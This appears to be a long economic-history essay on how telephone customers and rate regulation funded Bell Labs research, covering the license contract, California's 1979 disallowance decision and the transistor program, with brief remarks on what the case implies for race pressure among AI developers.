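# Monopoly funding of long-term research at Bell Labs, and what it implies for AI development

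## What were the Bell System and Bell Labs, and why do they matter to the debate on AI races?

The Bell System was the group of companies, headed by the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T), that ran most of the US telephone network from the late nineteenth century until 1984. Bell Telephone Laboratories, or Bell Labs, was its research arm. Scientists there invented the transistor and the solar cell, founded information theory and wrote the Unix operating system. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) describes Bell Labs as arguably the most innovative industrial laboratory in the world in the mid-twentieth century.

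For most of the twentieth century AT&T had few serious competitors. Government regulators controlled its prices, and telephone customers paid for much of its research at Bell Labs through their bills. In the current debate about artificial intelligence, one side argues that rival developers push each other to release new systems too early. Bell Labs is useful to that debate as evidence of what a technical organization did with almost no competition.

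### The four parts of the system

AT&T, the parent company, held stock in the other companies, managed the system as a whole and, through its Long Lines department, carried calls between cities and states. The operating companies were local telephone companies, such as New York Telephone and Illinois Bell, that owned the wires and exchanges in their territories and sold service to homes and businesses. Western Electric manufactured the telephones, cable and switching equipment. Bell Labs, which AT&T and Western Electric owned equally, did the research and designed what Western Electric built.

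Telephone customers' money reached Bell Labs entirely through companies in the same corporate family. In the 1950s, a customer in Chicago paid Illinois Bell a monthly charge that included rent for the telephone. Illinois Bell had bought that telephone from Western Electric, which had built it to a Bell Labs design. Illinois Bell also paid AT&T a fee under the license contract for central services, including research. The 22 local operating companies that AT&T gave up in 1984 held about three-quarters of the system's assets, according to American Heritage's *Breaking Connection*.

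The table compares figures for 1956 and 1974. The 1956 figures combine market shares from Watzinger and colleagues with official data from *Statistics of the Communications Industry in the United States* (1958), by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates interstate telephone service. The 1974 figures come from Watzinger and Schnitzer's *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (2022).

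| | 1956 | 1974 |
|---|---|---|
| Local service | about 85% of all US telephones | more than 85% of service |
| Long distance | 98% of facilities | 85% of service |
| Telephone equipment | more than 90% of production | 82% of the market |
| Employees | 657,972, without officials, Western Electric or Bell Labs | about 1 million |
| Revenue | $5.96 billion, telephone companies only | $145.5 billion in 2020 dollars, or 1.7% of US GDP |

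The two columns are not exactly comparable. The 1956 long-distance figure counts facilities that AT&T owned or controlled, while the 1974 figure counts services sold, so the fall from 98% to 85% is a poor measure of how much market share AT&T lost. The FCC's 1956 totals also include two affiliates, in Cincinnati and southern New England, that AT&T only partly owned. None of this changes the general picture. The FCC's *22d Annual Report* (1956) put the Bell System's share of the telephone business at about five-sixths.

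The Bell System also employed many people who had nothing to do with research. More than a third of its 657,972 employees in 1956 were telephone operators. By 1974 it had more employees than any other private company in the country, and Watzinger and Schnitzer calculate that its revenue was larger, relative to the American economy, than Apple's or Alphabet's in 2020.

### From patents to regulation

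The first Bell monopoly rested on Alexander Graham Bell's patents. When they expired, in 1893 and 1894, thousands of independent telephone companies entered the business. According to the FCC, the country had 266,400 telephones at the end of 1893 and 6.1 million at the end of 1907. Bell grew too, but its market share fell to 55.5% in 1902 and 49.2% in 1907, according to Yamaguchi (山口) in *ヴェイル時代のベル・システム* ("The Bell System in the Vail Era").

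In 1907 Theodore Vail returned as president of AT&T. He wanted to join the country's telephones into a single network under AT&T's leadership, a policy the company advertised as "One Policy, One System, Universal Service". He bought competing companies and, unusually for a businessman of the period, welcomed government regulation as a substitute for competition. "Effective, aggressive competition, and regulation and control are inconsistent with each other," he wrote in AT&T's annual report for 1910, as quoted by Mises Wire, a free-market outlet hostile to his policy. In 1910 Congress also put interstate telephone service under a federal regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission.

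Vail's purchases soon led to an antitrust case. AT&T settled it with a letter dated 19 December 1913 from vice president Nathan Kingsbury to the Attorney General. Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance* lists the letter's three promises. AT&T would sell its roughly 30% stake in Western Union, the dominant telegraph company. It would not buy competing telephone companies if the Interstate Commerce Commission objected, and it would let independent local exchanges connect to its long-distance lines.

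On the same day, President Woodrow Wilson (1913), in *Woodrow Wilson to James Clark McReynolds*, told his Attorney General how gratifying it was that the company should "volunteer to adjust the business to the conditions of competition". But the Kingsbury Commitment let AT&T keep its local companies, its long-distance lines and Western Electric, and make further purchases if the regulator did not object. The competition that Wilson expected did not last. Over the following decades the Bell System became a private monopoly whose prices public commissions controlled, and it kept that form until 1984. State commissions supervised the operating companies, and from 1934 the FCC supervised interstate service.

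AT&T and Western Electric founded Bell Labs in January 1925, largely out of Western Electric's engineering department, with about 3,600 engineers, scientists and support staff. Most of its work was practical, but from the start its managers also paid for basic research, meaning work to understand phenomena with no particular product in view. According to Watzinger and colleagues, they did so because nobody in 1925 knew which branch of science would help with electrical communication, and the Bell System was so large that a discovery in almost any branch was likely to be useful to some part of it. Harold Arnold, the first head of research, listed relevant fields ranging from metallurgy, magnetism and optics to physiology, psychology and meteorology.

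Bell Labs was small compared with the business that supported it. In 1950 it employed 6,000 people, about a third of them professional scientists and engineers. The telephone companies that reported to the FCC employed about 565,000 people that year, more than ninety times as many. Bell companies made up most of this group by size.

The main dates are these:

- 1907: Theodore Vail returns as president of AT&T, with about half of the market in the hands of independent companies.
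- 1913: AT&T makes the Kingsbury Commitment and avoids an antitrust trial.
- 1925: AT&T and Western Electric found Bell Labs.
- 1934: Congress creates the FCC, which takes over federal regulation of the telephone business.
- 1949–1956: The Department of Justice sues to separate Western Electric from AT&T. The case ends in a consent decree, a settlement with the force of a court order, which leaves the Bell System whole but opens its patents.
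- 1974: The Department of Justice files a second suit.
- 1982–1984: AT&T agrees in January 1982 to give up its operating companies. The separation takes effect on 1 January 1984.
- 1996: AT&T spins off its manufacturing business, with most of Bell Labs, as Lucent Technologies.
- 2016 to the present: The Finnish company Nokia owns Bell Labs, after buying Lucent's successor, Alcatel-Lucent.

### Monopoly rent, rate-of-return regulation and foreclosure

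In economics, monopoly rent is income that a firm can collect only because its customers have no other supplier. If a competitor could profitably offer telephone service for $5 a month but the only company in town charges $7, the extra $2 is monopoly rent.

Rate-of-return regulation is a way of limiting that rent. The regulator adds up the costs it accepts as legitimate, then adds a permitted percentage on the capital that the company has invested, and sets prices to bring in the total:

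allowed revenue = approved costs + (permitted rate of return × invested capital)

Suppose a telephone company has approved costs of $80 million a year and invested capital of $200 million, and the regulator permits a return of 6%. The company may then collect $92 million a year. If its approved costs rise by $1 million, so does the amount it may collect. The method limits profit, but the company can probably recover whatever the regulator accepts as a cost.

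In 1956, the Bell telephone companies took in $5.96 billion in revenue. They spent $3.97 billion on operating expenses and $1.18 billion on taxes, which left $0.81 billion. The FCC calculated that all the larger telephone companies, Bell and independent, together earned 6.5% on the net value of their plant. Many separate decisions produced that return, since each state commission set rates for its own territory.

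Foreclosure means using control of one market to keep rivals out of another. AT&T controlled the local lines, and anyone who wanted to sell telephones or long-distance calls had to reach customers through them. AT&T's published terms of service barred customers from attaching equipment the telephone company had not supplied, unless the terms specifically allowed it. History of Computer Communications dates this rule to 1911. Under it, a rival manufacturer could build a better telephone and still have no one to sell it to. A rival long-distance carrier likewise had no business if the local Bell company refused to connect it to subscribers.

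Economists disagree about how strong a motive AT&T had to behave this way. Watzinger and Schnitzer note that because regulators held down profits on local service, AT&T may have had a reason to shut rivals out of equipment and long distance, where regulation was looser and its subsidiaries could earn more. But they also note that the FCC was responsible for preventing this.

### The argument in four claims

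People who admire Bell Labs often run several ideas together when they say that monopoly made it great. For a fair test it helps to separate them. The argument is a chain of four claims:

1. A firm without rivals has a secure income.
2. It spends some of that income on long-term research.
3. It can wait before it deploys what the research produces.
4. It uses the wait to make the technology sound.

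The first claim is more about the security of a monopolist's profits than their size. A regulated monopolist may earn a modest return, but it can expect to earn a similar one in ten years, which matters a good deal when planning a ten-year research program. A firm with strong competitors risks losing its customers before the program pays off, or having a competitor copy the results.

None of the later claims follows automatically from the one before it. A firm with a secure income might pay larger dividends instead of funding research, or it might fund excellent research and still rush the results into use. A firm that can wait may do so for reasons unrelated to quality, such as getting more years of service from equipment it has already bought. Only the final claim is directly about safety or reliability, and it needs its own evidence, such as records of what engineers tested and changed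 during the delay.

All four claims also concern the difference that the absence of rivals makes, so a list of Bell Labs' achievements cannot establish them by itself. Testing them requires comparing Bell Labs with other well-funded laboratories of the time, and comparing AT&T before and after competitors arrived. This is easier because the government changed AT&T's position twice, in 1956 and in 1984, and economists have measured some of what followed.

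The connection with AI is race pressure, the incentive to develop or release a technology sooner, or with less care, because a rival may do so first. A developer that spends six extra months testing a system may lose customers, investors or a military advantage to one that does not. One proposed remedy is a joint frontier project, in which several states or companies would develop the most advanced AI together instead of competing. Merging the competitors would remove one reason to hurry, but it would not by itself give the project a reason to be careful, or money for research with no early payoff. An advocate of such a project therefore has good reason to hope that freedom from rivals tends to bring patience and investment in foundations. If either is missing, the project's founders would have to provide it deliberately, for instance through a protected research budget or an outside regulator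 with power to delay a release.

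## How did telephone customers pay for the research?

Telephone customers paid for Bell Labs through the license contract fee and through the price of equipment, which included the cost of designing it. Regulators generally accepted both as costs of providing telephone service, so AT&T did not have to take the money out of its profits. Bell Labs also earned income from military contracts, which the government paid for directly.

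### How research entered the telephone bill

With approved costs divided into their three main parts, the formula for a regulated company's revenue is:

allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (permitted rate of return × invested capital)

Operating costs are wages, repairs and other day-to-day spending. Depreciation spreads the price of long-lived equipment over the years the company uses it. Invested capital, which regulators call the rate base, is mainly the cost of that equipment minus the depreciation customers have already paid.

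In September 1964, The New Republic reported that the FCC let AT&T count the cost of Bell Labs as an operating expense. The first term of the formula therefore included research as well as operators' wages.

The company in the earlier example is allowed to collect $92 million a year, of which $12 million is profit, a 6% return on its capital. Suppose it spends another $1 million on research. If the regulator approves the cost, customers pay the extra million and investors still receive $12 million. If the regulator refuses, which is called a disallowance, the company can still collect only $92 million, and the research comes out of profit. Ignoring taxes, investors then receive $11 million, a 5.5% return. The cost of research to a regulated company's owners therefore depended heavily on whether regulators approved it.

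A firm with competitors cannot count on passing the cost of research to its customers in this way, because some customers may switch to a rival that has not added that cost to its prices.

### The two streams into Bell Labs

The fullest public account of this funding comes from a California dispute over telephone rates. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision No. 90362* (1979) examined what Pacific Telephone, the state's Bell operating company, paid to AT&T. Bell Labs, a nonprofit corporation, divided most of its work for the Bell System into two categories with different funding sources.

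| | Research and fundamental development | Specific design and development |
|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Basic and applied research, network planning | Prototypes, field trials, information for manufacturing |
| Who paid Bell Labs | AT&T, which charged the operating companies and its own Long Lines department | Western Electric |
| How customers paid | As an operating cost, usually in the same year | Through equipment prices, mostly over the life of the equipment |

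The difference in timing follows from the revenue formula. When an operating company bought a switching machine, the price became part of its invested capital. Suppose $1 million of that price covered design work, the machine lasted 20 years, and regulators permitted a 6% return. Customers would repay the $1 million through depreciation at $50,000 a year, plus 6% a year on the unpaid balance, or about $630,000 over the 20 years. A million dollars of fundamental research, by contrast, would cost them $1 million at once and earn AT&T's investors no return.

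Estimates of the relative size of the two streams differ. Bolter, McConnaughey and colleagues, writing about telecommunications after the breakup, put specific design and development at 60% of Bell Labs' research budget in 1979 and fundamental research and systems engineering at 40%. Kenneth McKay, an executive vice president of Bell Labs, had told the California Public Utilities Commission that specific design took about 45% of the laboratory's total effort. The percentages may be of different totals, since Bell Labs also wrote business software for the operating companies under separate funding. By either estimate, about 45% or more of the work was engineering for particular products, so Bell Labs' whole budget is a poor measure of what the Bell System spent on long-term research.

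### The license contract

The license contract began as a patent agreement. On 7 May 1880 a predecessor of AT&T gave a predecessor of Pacific Telephone the right to lease its telephones, and promised to defend it in patent lawsuits. By the middle of the twentieth century the contract covered much more. Chief Justice Lusk (1950), in *Pacific Tel. & Tel. Co. v. Flagg*, an Oregon Supreme Court case, listed what AT&T undertook to provide:

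- the use of its patents;
- continuing research in telephony, and the right to use the results;
- a supply of equipment at reasonable prices;
- advice on engineering, accounting, law, personnel and finance;
- connections to the rest of the Bell System.

AT&T had the same contract with its other operating companies in the United States.

For most of the twentieth century, the operating companies paid for all this with a percentage of their revenue. According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision No. 42529* (1949), AT&T set the fee at 4.5% in 1902 and reduced it in stages, under pressure from regulators and courts. The rate was 1.5% from 1929 and 1% from October 1948. AT&T kept the right to raise it to 2.5% on four months' notice, without Pacific's consent. At the 1% rate, about ten cents of a customer's $10 bill went to AT&T for all the central services, and Bell Labs received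 only part of that.

A percentage fee is a convenient way to fund long-term research. AT&T's income from the contract grew with the telephone business. Bell Labs did not have to persuade about twenty operating companies each year that particular projects would be worth the money, and a decade without a useful discovery would not have reduced the fee.

The fee rose with revenue, which made it hard to defend before regulators. The California Public Utilities Commission had recently granted Pacific three temporary rate increases, which also raised Pacific's payment to AT&T by about $330,000 a year. The commission saw no matching increase in the services AT&T provided. Pacific then counted the larger fee among the costs that justified its rates. The commission also noted that AT&T charged its own Long Lines department according to cost, and asked why the operating companies should pay on a different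 basis.

But the fee did not set the research budget, because AT&T received the money and decided how much to spend on Bell Labs and how much on its other services. AT&T also said the fee was too low. In 1946 Pacific's California operations paid $2.8 million, while an AT&T witness calculated that the services had cost more than $4 million. The commission's staff put the cost at $2.4 million. Most of the gap between the two estimates came from AT&T's costs as an investor, such as taxes on its investment earnings and the cost of keeping cash ready for the operating companies. The staff thought shareholders should bear those costs.

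In October 1974 AT&T replaced the percentage with a cost study. Each year it calculated what the central services had cost and divided the total among the operating companies and Long Lines. It added a return on the capital it used to provide the services, plus the income tax on that return, and subtracted its income from patent royalties.

The change raised Pacific's license contract payments from $29.6 million in 1974 to $46.7 million in 1975, an increase of 57%. Figures from the California Public Utilities Commission suggest that research accounted for only about $2.3 million of the $17 million increase. Pacific's share of the cost of research and fundamental development rose from $16.8 million to $19.2 million. That share had already grown steadily under the percentage fee, from $6.5 million in 1965 to $14.2 million in 1973, about as fast as Pacific's total payments to AT&T.

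The contract lasted until the 1984 breakup. Bolter and colleagues report that the operating companies paid $464.5 million under it in 1982 for fundamental research and systems engineering. The comparable charge was about $218 million in the year to April 1976, though high inflation explains much of the rise.

### The California decision of 1979

Pacific applied for higher rates in 1975. The commission settled most of the case in 1977 but held separate hearings on the license contract to decide how much customers should contribute toward Pacific's payment to AT&T. It issued its decision on 5 June 1979.

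In the 12 months to 30 April 1976, Bell Labs charged AT&T $218.0 million for research and fundamental development. AT&T allotted $20.2 million of this to Pacific, or about 9%. Bell Labs accounted for only about 40% of the cost of the whole license contract. The rest paid for AT&T departments such as marketing, engineering, treasury and public relations.

In its bills, Bell Labs divided the $218.0 million mainly by type of equipment. General research was the largest item, at about $85 million, followed by switching at $50 million and transmission at $48 million. McKay gave the commission a division by type of work, which he described as approximate. Basic research, such as studies of how electrons behave in semiconductors, took about 25%, or $55 million. Applied research, such as testing whether a new technology was feasible and reliable enough for the network, took 40%, or $87 million. Most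 of the remaining $76 million went to systems engineering, which planned the network as a whole, including how it should handle heavy traffic, equipment failures and new technology. The rest paid for patent work and for quality assurance, a group that checked equipment on behalf of the operating companies and could stop Western Electric from shipping it.

These figures give a rough estimate of what telephone customers paid for basic research. In 1977 the license contract made up 2.08% of Pacific's operating expenses, including taxes. If Bell Labs received 40% of that and spent a quarter of its share on basic research, then basic research accounted for about 20 cents of every $100 in Pacific's expenses.

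#### The staff's case against the charge

Two accountants on the commission's staff spent two years studying the contract. One of them, Lloyd Humphrey, reviewed 85 of the documents in which Bell Labs authorized and described its projects. He concluded that $153.9 million of the $218.0 million, or 71%, was for work related to products. On this view, Western Electric should have paid for that work and added the cost to its prices, which would have cut Pacific's share of the research bill from $20.2 million to $6.4 million.

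Humphrey gave several reasons. Research at Bell Labs had led to many useful devices, including the transistor, the laser and the solar cell, and without it Western Electric's design work would have had nothing to start from. The accounts of the two streams also contained matching projects. AT&T paid for "Fundamental Development of Magnetic Devices" and Western Electric paid for "Development and Design of Magnetic Devices", and people in the same departments worked on both. The operating companies also paid the bill but did not have the final say over the budget.

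The staff's main concern was competition. By the 1970s other manufacturers were selling telephone equipment to Bell's customers, and these manufacturers had to recover their research costs through their prices. Western Electric could charge less if telephone customers had already paid for some of its research. Thirty years earlier, a witness for cities in the Los Angeles area had made a similar argument to the commission, saying that Western Electric's prices should cover the whole cost of Bell Labs.

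The California Interconnect Association and the company ComPath, both on the competitors' side, found one example. A Bell Labs project dealt mainly with business telephone systems, in particular Western Electric's Dimension, a switchboard for a company's internal telephones. The work included testing the switchboard's features and building models for setting prices. Bell Labs classed the project as systems engineering, so the license contract covered its entire authorized budget, about $7 million over 1975 and 1976. Humphrey had missed this in an earlier review, which listed the project as a proper charge to customers.

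#### The company's reply

Pacific argued that Humphrey, an accountant without scientific training, had misunderstood the work. McKay pointed out that the first transistor was a laboratory device with no commercial use. It showed that a solid material could amplify a signal, but turning it into a product took a separate program with false starts. Research on a technology also continued after product development began. For example, Bell Labs had studied microwave radio since the late 1930s and was still measuring how rain affected it.

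McKay's best example of work for the operating companies was research on the lasers in optical cables. Two years earlier, the lasers had lasted an average of 10,000 hours, or a little over a year, which was far too short for general use. Basic researchers developed a way to measure how the lasers aged and traced the failures to elements moving within the crystal. Applied researchers then designed a structure that avoided the problem. Average life rose to a million hours, and Bell Labs was aiming for at least 10 million. A telephone company needs this kind of knowledge no matter which manufacturer supplies its equipment.

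Other examples were more ordinary. A Pacific manager listed 22 projects that Humphrey had classed as product-related, including methods for removing water from underground cables, estimating the extent of telephone fraud and deciding when to repair old cable. The projects helped Pacific run equipment it already owned.

Morris Tanenbaum, an AT&T vice president, warned that much of the research would probably end if the operating companies stopped paying for it. He said its scope went well beyond what manufacturers normally supported, and that no single operating company was likely to support basic research on that scale by itself. His argument is close to the general one that monopoly makes long-term research possible. But AT&T was defending its revenue, and the commission had no comparable case in which to test his prediction of what would happen without the contract.

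#### What the commission allowed

The California Public Utilities Commission found that both sides had overstated their positions. It saw no basis for Humphrey's view that every new method depends on a new product, but the project documents showed more overlap with Western Electric's work than McKay's testimony had suggested. The commission decided that customers should pay for work whose "direct and primary benefit" went to them, even if it also led to products, but not for work whose main purpose was to develop products that competed with other manufacturers' products.

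| Type of work | Staff's proposal | Commission's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Basic and applied research | Refuse nearly all | Allow half |
| Systems engineering | Allow or refuse each project | Allow half |
| Quality assurance | Refuse | Allow in full |
| Patent administration | Pay for it out of royalties | Allow in full |

The commission split the cost of basic and applied research 50-50 because it reasoned that the research was equally useful for improving the network and for designing competitive products. It did not measure the benefits. It chose the same split for systems engineering, partly because Pacific had refused to produce the documents for six projects. Quality assurance was treated differently because its staff acted for the buyer, and the commission thought that having the manufacturer pay them would defeat the purpose.

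The commission disallowed $16.0 million a year of Pacific's costs within California across the whole license contract, including marketing and public relations. Earlier decisions had already removed part of this by applying standard percentages, so the new ruling reduced the revenue Pacific could collect by only $5.8 million a year. Pacific also had to propose a plan for refunds.

### What regulators could refuse and what they could not stop

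The commission could keep half of the research cost out of California's telephone rates, but it could not make Pacific pay AT&T less or tell Bell Labs what to study. The California Supreme Court had settled this nearly thirty years earlier.

In 1948 the California Public Utilities Commission ordered Pacific to propose a new arrangement with AT&T based on the cost of the services, but AT&T would not agree to the commission's figure. The commission concluded that the contract was not a real bargain, because AT&T owned 87.93% of Pacific's stock and was "merely dealing with itself". In 1949 it ordered Pacific to pay no more than the reasonable cost or value of what it received, starting at $2.25 million a year. The 1% fee came to about $2.5 million, only about $250,000 more, and the larger issue was who would control the payments.

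Pacific took the order to court and won. In *Pacific Tel. & Tel. Co. v. Public Utilities Com*, Justice Traynor (1950) wrote for the majority that the commission could disallow an unreasonable payment when it set rates, but that the legislature had not given it power to dictate the terms of Pacific's contracts. He reasoned that almost every contract affects a utility's costs, so a commission that could rewrite them all would in effect be managing the company. Pacific's managers could still pay AT&T more than the commission would allow if they took the excess out of profits.

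A disallowance therefore moved the cost to shareholders but did not change the research program. By 1979 AT&T owned about 90% of Pacific, so it bore most of the loss. It could respond by cutting the charge, but it did not have to. Commissions also could not order Western Electric to lower its prices. They could refuse to let an operating company recover an excessive price from customers, as California had done.

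Regulators in other states also found the contract hard to challenge. In Oregon, state law gave the utilities commissioner explicit power over payments between related companies, and the commissioner rejected Pacific's proposed payment of $363,000 for 1948. The Oregon Supreme Court reversed a ruling that had largely upheld the commissioner's orders. Chief Justice Lusk noted that the commissioner had never found that the services were unnecessary or that they were available elsewhere for less. The US Supreme Court had asked for the same kind of evidence in 1930, when it sent an Illinois case back for specific findings on what AT&T's services cost.

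Such evidence was expensive to collect. The California Public Utilities Commission believed its 1979 decision was the first complete investigation of the license contract, about sixty years after AT&T signed the first agreement of that form. In earlier cases, the commission had estimated how much to disallow without a detailed study. Yet California was a relatively strict regulator. In 1964 it had ordered Pacific to cut its rates by $41 million a year over a separate dispute about accounting and profits. Other states had probably examined the research charge even less. Bell Labs' income was secure partly because AT&T's customers had no other supplier and partly because few regulators had the staff to question the research charge.

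### The Averch–Johnson effect

In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson argued that rate-of-return regulation, which limits a company's profit, can lead the company to invest in more capital than it needs. EBSCO's *AT&T Is Ordered to Reduce Charges* describes the same weakness in the FCC's regulation of AT&T.

The effect depends on the gap between the permitted return and the cost of capital, which is the return that investors require before they will supply money:

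profit above the cost of capital = (permitted rate of return − cost of capital) × invested capital

Suppose regulators permit a return of 7% and investors require 6%. A company with $200 million of invested capital then earns $2 million a year more than its investors require. If it buys another $10 million of equipment, and regulators let it raise prices to cover the cost, it earns a further $100,000 a year above that requirement. It gains even if hiring more staff would have provided the same service more cheaply. The incentive disappears if the permitted return equals the return investors require. If the permitted return is lower, the company has a reason to invest too little.

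This effect does not predict high spending on research, though people sometimes use it to explain Bell Labs' generous budget. The license contract was an operating cost, so another $10 million of fundamental research raised allowed revenue by $10 million and left profit unchanged, while another $10 million of equipment added to profit every year. If anything, the effect would lead managers to prefer equipment to research. It would also give them a reason to favor research that required more equipment over research that let the network run with less.

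The prediction is different for specific design and development. Western Electric included that cost in the price of its equipment, which the operating companies then added to their invested capital. An expensive design could therefore increase permitted profit, as long as regulators accepted the price. This is an incentive to build elaborate, costly equipment, and it has little to do with long-term research such as studying semiconductors for twenty years.

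The theory also assumes that regulators hold profit at the limit, but in practice the FCC did not. The New Republic reported that the FCC considered about 7.25% a reasonable return on AT&T's interstate business in the early 1960s. AT&T earned between 7.7% and 7.9% in each year from 1960 to 1963, although the FCC had repeatedly tried to lower its return. The magazine estimated that half a percentage point of return was worth about $50 million. In 1962 AT&T's witnesses told the FCC that earnings were too low, but they asked it only to leave rates alone so that the company could improve its earnings through its own management.

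The request made sense because advances in electronics and growing traffic were lowering the cost of each call. If rates stayed the same while costs fell, AT&T kept the difference until regulators lowered rates, a delay economists call regulatory lag. This gave AT&T a direct financial reason to support research that would make the network cheaper to run, the opposite of what the Averch–Johnson effect suggests. But the gain was temporary. According to EBSCO, the FCC decided in July 1967 that AT&T's return should fall from 8.5% to between 7% and 7.5%, which reduced its revenue by $120 million a year. A program that needed twenty years to pay off could not rely on regulators taking that long to act.

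### Was it monopoly rent or a levy?

Most of the money for fundamental research came from sources other than monopoly rent, if that term means profit above what a competitive firm could earn. An unregulated monopolist can spend that profit on research if it likes, but doing so leaves less for its shareholders. AT&T's managers seldom faced that choice, because regulators counted approved research as a cost of telephone service and set the permitted profit separately.

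The National Research Council's *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (2006) calls the arrangement a tax on the operating companies' service revenues, approved by state regulators. The comparison best fits the years of the percentage fee, when customers paid in proportion to their bills and could not avoid the charge without giving up their telephones. It is misleading in one respect, because AT&T, a private company, set the rate and decided how to spend the proceeds, whereas a legislature would do both for a tax. Regulators could only object afterwards.

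The arrangement still depended on monopoly. AT&T could confidently pass on the cost of research because its customers had nowhere else to go, which is the usual condition for monopoly rent. AT&T also collected some rent in the narrower sense. When it earned more than the FCC's target, it could spend the excess on anything. When California disallowed half of the research charge and AT&T continued to bill for it, profits from a protected business covered the difference. But most of the funding came from approved costs.

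This distinction limits what the Bell System can show about monopolies in general. AT&T gave up little profit to fund its research, whereas the argument that freedom from rivals leads to long-term research usually assumes that a comfortable firm will choose to give up some. AT&T's research depended on customers who could not leave and on regulators who agreed to treat research as a cost of telephone service. A monopolist without such regulators would have to pay for the same work out of its owners' money. The funding rules also do not explain why AT&T's managers chose to spend some $55 million a year on basic science, since many other approved expenses were also nearly free to shareholders.

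## What did the money buy, and how long did the work take?

Most of the money paid for engineering on the telephone network. Research took about a tenth of Bell Labs' budget, and the best-known research projects lasted from a few years to more than four decades.

Jon Gertner, a journalist who wrote a history of Bell Labs, calls its attachment to a monopoly the most fortunate part of its situation (*What the Legendary Bell Labs Can Teach Us About Innovation*, The Wall Street Journal, March 2026). Without competitors pressing them, he writes, its engineers had "the luxury of working out difficult ideas over decades". His example is cellular telephony, which Bell Labs conceived in the late 1940s and tested in Chicago in the late 1970s.

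A project can last for decades because managers protect it, or because it costs so little that nobody bothers to end it. To tell which happened at Bell Labs, it helps to know how many people did research, what they spent, and who could have stopped them.

### A small research division

| Year | Employees | Research |
|---|---|---|
| 1925 | about 3,600 | |
| 1950 | about 6,000 | |
| About 1960 | about 11,000 | about 500 scientists and engineers |
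| 1965 | more than 14,000 | about 6% of employees |
| 1982 | about 25,000 | about 10% of a $2 billion budget |

The economist Richard Nelson interviewed scientists and managers at Bell Labs for his study of the transistor, *The Link Between Science and Invention* (1962). It reports that in about 1960 only a third of the employees were professional scientists and engineers. The rest were technical aides, clerks and other support staff. About 85% of the professionals were developing particular devices and systems for the telephone network or the military.

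Michael Noll, an engineer at the main laboratory in Murray Hill, New Jersey, in the 1960s, gives a similar account. In *Memories*, Noll (2015) puts the formal Research Area at about 6% of employees for most of Bell Labs' history, which would be roughly 850 people in 1965. Research took a larger share of the budget, about 12%, because some development departments also did research. In the mid-1960s, all this research cost about 0.3% of the Bell System's revenue, or three cents of a $10 phone bill.

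The 1982 figures come from *Effects of Deregulation and Divestiture on Research*, by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress. It counts 3,000 employees with doctorates and 5,000 with master's degrees. A tenth of the budget was about $200 million, roughly in line with Kenneth McKay's figures for 1976 once adjusted for inflation. OTA also notes that most of this research was applied.

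AT&T could support several hundred researchers for decades without much effect on telephone bills or profits. This helps explain the long projects, but it also makes them weaker evidence that AT&T was unusually willing to make sacrifices for research.

### How managers chose problems

Mervin Kelly did more than anyone else to shape this system. He joined Western Electric as a physicist during the First World War, became Bell Labs' director of research in 1936 and was its president from 1951 to 1959. The engineer John Pierce, who worked under him, wrote his memoir for the National Academy of Sciences. Pierce (1975), in *Mervin Joe Kelly*, describes how Kelly divided technical work into three parts:

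- Research and fundamental development had no schedule. Its staff produced new knowledge, materials and methods.
- Systems engineering took about 10% of the scientific and technical staff. Its staff decided which new systems were worth developing and set their technical and economic goals.
- Specific development followed a detailed program based on the systems engineers' plans.

The systems engineers came from research, development and telephone operations, and kept in close touch with all three. Their studies led to projects such as microwave radio links, television transmission over cable and a new telephone set. They largely decided which research results went into the network, though they did not choose the scientists' topics.

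Kelly thought that developers should not start until the necessary knowledge existed. When Bell Labs studied the Nike antiaircraft missile, the planners found one gap, in radar technology, and researchers closed it before the main project began. Kelly said that other military projects had tried to save time by mixing research with development, and had lost time instead. Nike is a good example of a developer waiting for firmer foundations, but it was a Cold War weapon, so a lack of rivals cannot explain the wait.

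Researchers had a good deal of freedom within limits. James Fisk, Kelly's successor as president, told Nelson that of a thousand scientific problems perhaps a hundred would be interesting, but only one or two would be rewarding to both science and the company. He wanted scientists to find those one or two themselves. The practical reason Nelson gives is that a scientist often has a hunch about a promising line of work well before he can explain it to a manager, so a manager who demands a full justification will probably reject some of the best ideas.

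Managers controlled the general direction of research mostly through hiring. Around 1960 Bell Labs had no geneticists and few organic chemists, but many specialists in solid-state physics, the study of solids such as crystals and metals. A scientist who became interested in a new field could usually explore it for a while. If the work attracted no interest, managers eventually asked him to return to something more relevant or leave. They asked this even of Karl Jansky, who had discovered radio waves from the Milky Way. Researchers also had to hand over a new device once they had a simple working model, so that development would not crowd out research.

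The money still came through annual budgets. Noll recalls that scientists requested equipment each year and managers reviewed the requests, sometimes imposing spending freezes. Departments with unspent equipment money in December occasionally had suppliers ship empty boxes so they would not lose the money. Department heads also ranked their scientists and engineers against one another each year to set pay.

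AT&T also did not provide everything Bell Labs wanted. According to Pierce, Kelly twice offered his resignation to AT&T's president because important work lacked funds, and he got the money both times. Bell Labs' share of the license contract income therefore depended partly on having a forceful president whom AT&T did not want to lose.

### The transistor

A telephone signal weakens as it travels, so long-distance lines need amplifiers. In the first half of the twentieth century these were vacuum tubes, which used a lot of power and eventually burned out. Kelly knew their limits well. Before he became director of research, his group raised the life of the tubes in telephone lines from 1,000 hours to 80,000, or about nine years.

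The transistor does the same job in a small piece of solid material. It grew out of research on semiconductors, materials such as silicon and germanium that conduct electricity less well than metals. In the 1930s Bell Labs' metallurgists learned to make very pure silicon and to add precise traces of other elements. Some elements produced n-type crystals, in which negatively charged electrons carry most of the current, and others produced p-type crystals, in which "holes" do. A hole is a place where an electron is missing, and it behaves like a positive charge.

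Kelly was also hiring physicists when the Depression had left most universities and companies short of money. On a visit to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), he met William Shockley and telephoned New York for permission to make him an offer, which Shockley accepted immediately. Gertner considers this hiring one of Kelly's most important decisions, since several of the recruits later worked on the transistor, the solar cell and communications satellites.

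The main decision about the transistor, made in the summer of 1945, was to bring the solid-state physicists together in one group. Shockley, who believed he could build a solid-state amplifier, persuaded Kelly and other managers to do it. Nelson puts the group's budget at about $500,000 a year, enough for 20 to 30 scientists, of whom probably fewer than half worked on semiconductors. The group's stated aim was to understand these materials, and the early project reports mentioned possible devices only as examples of what might follow.

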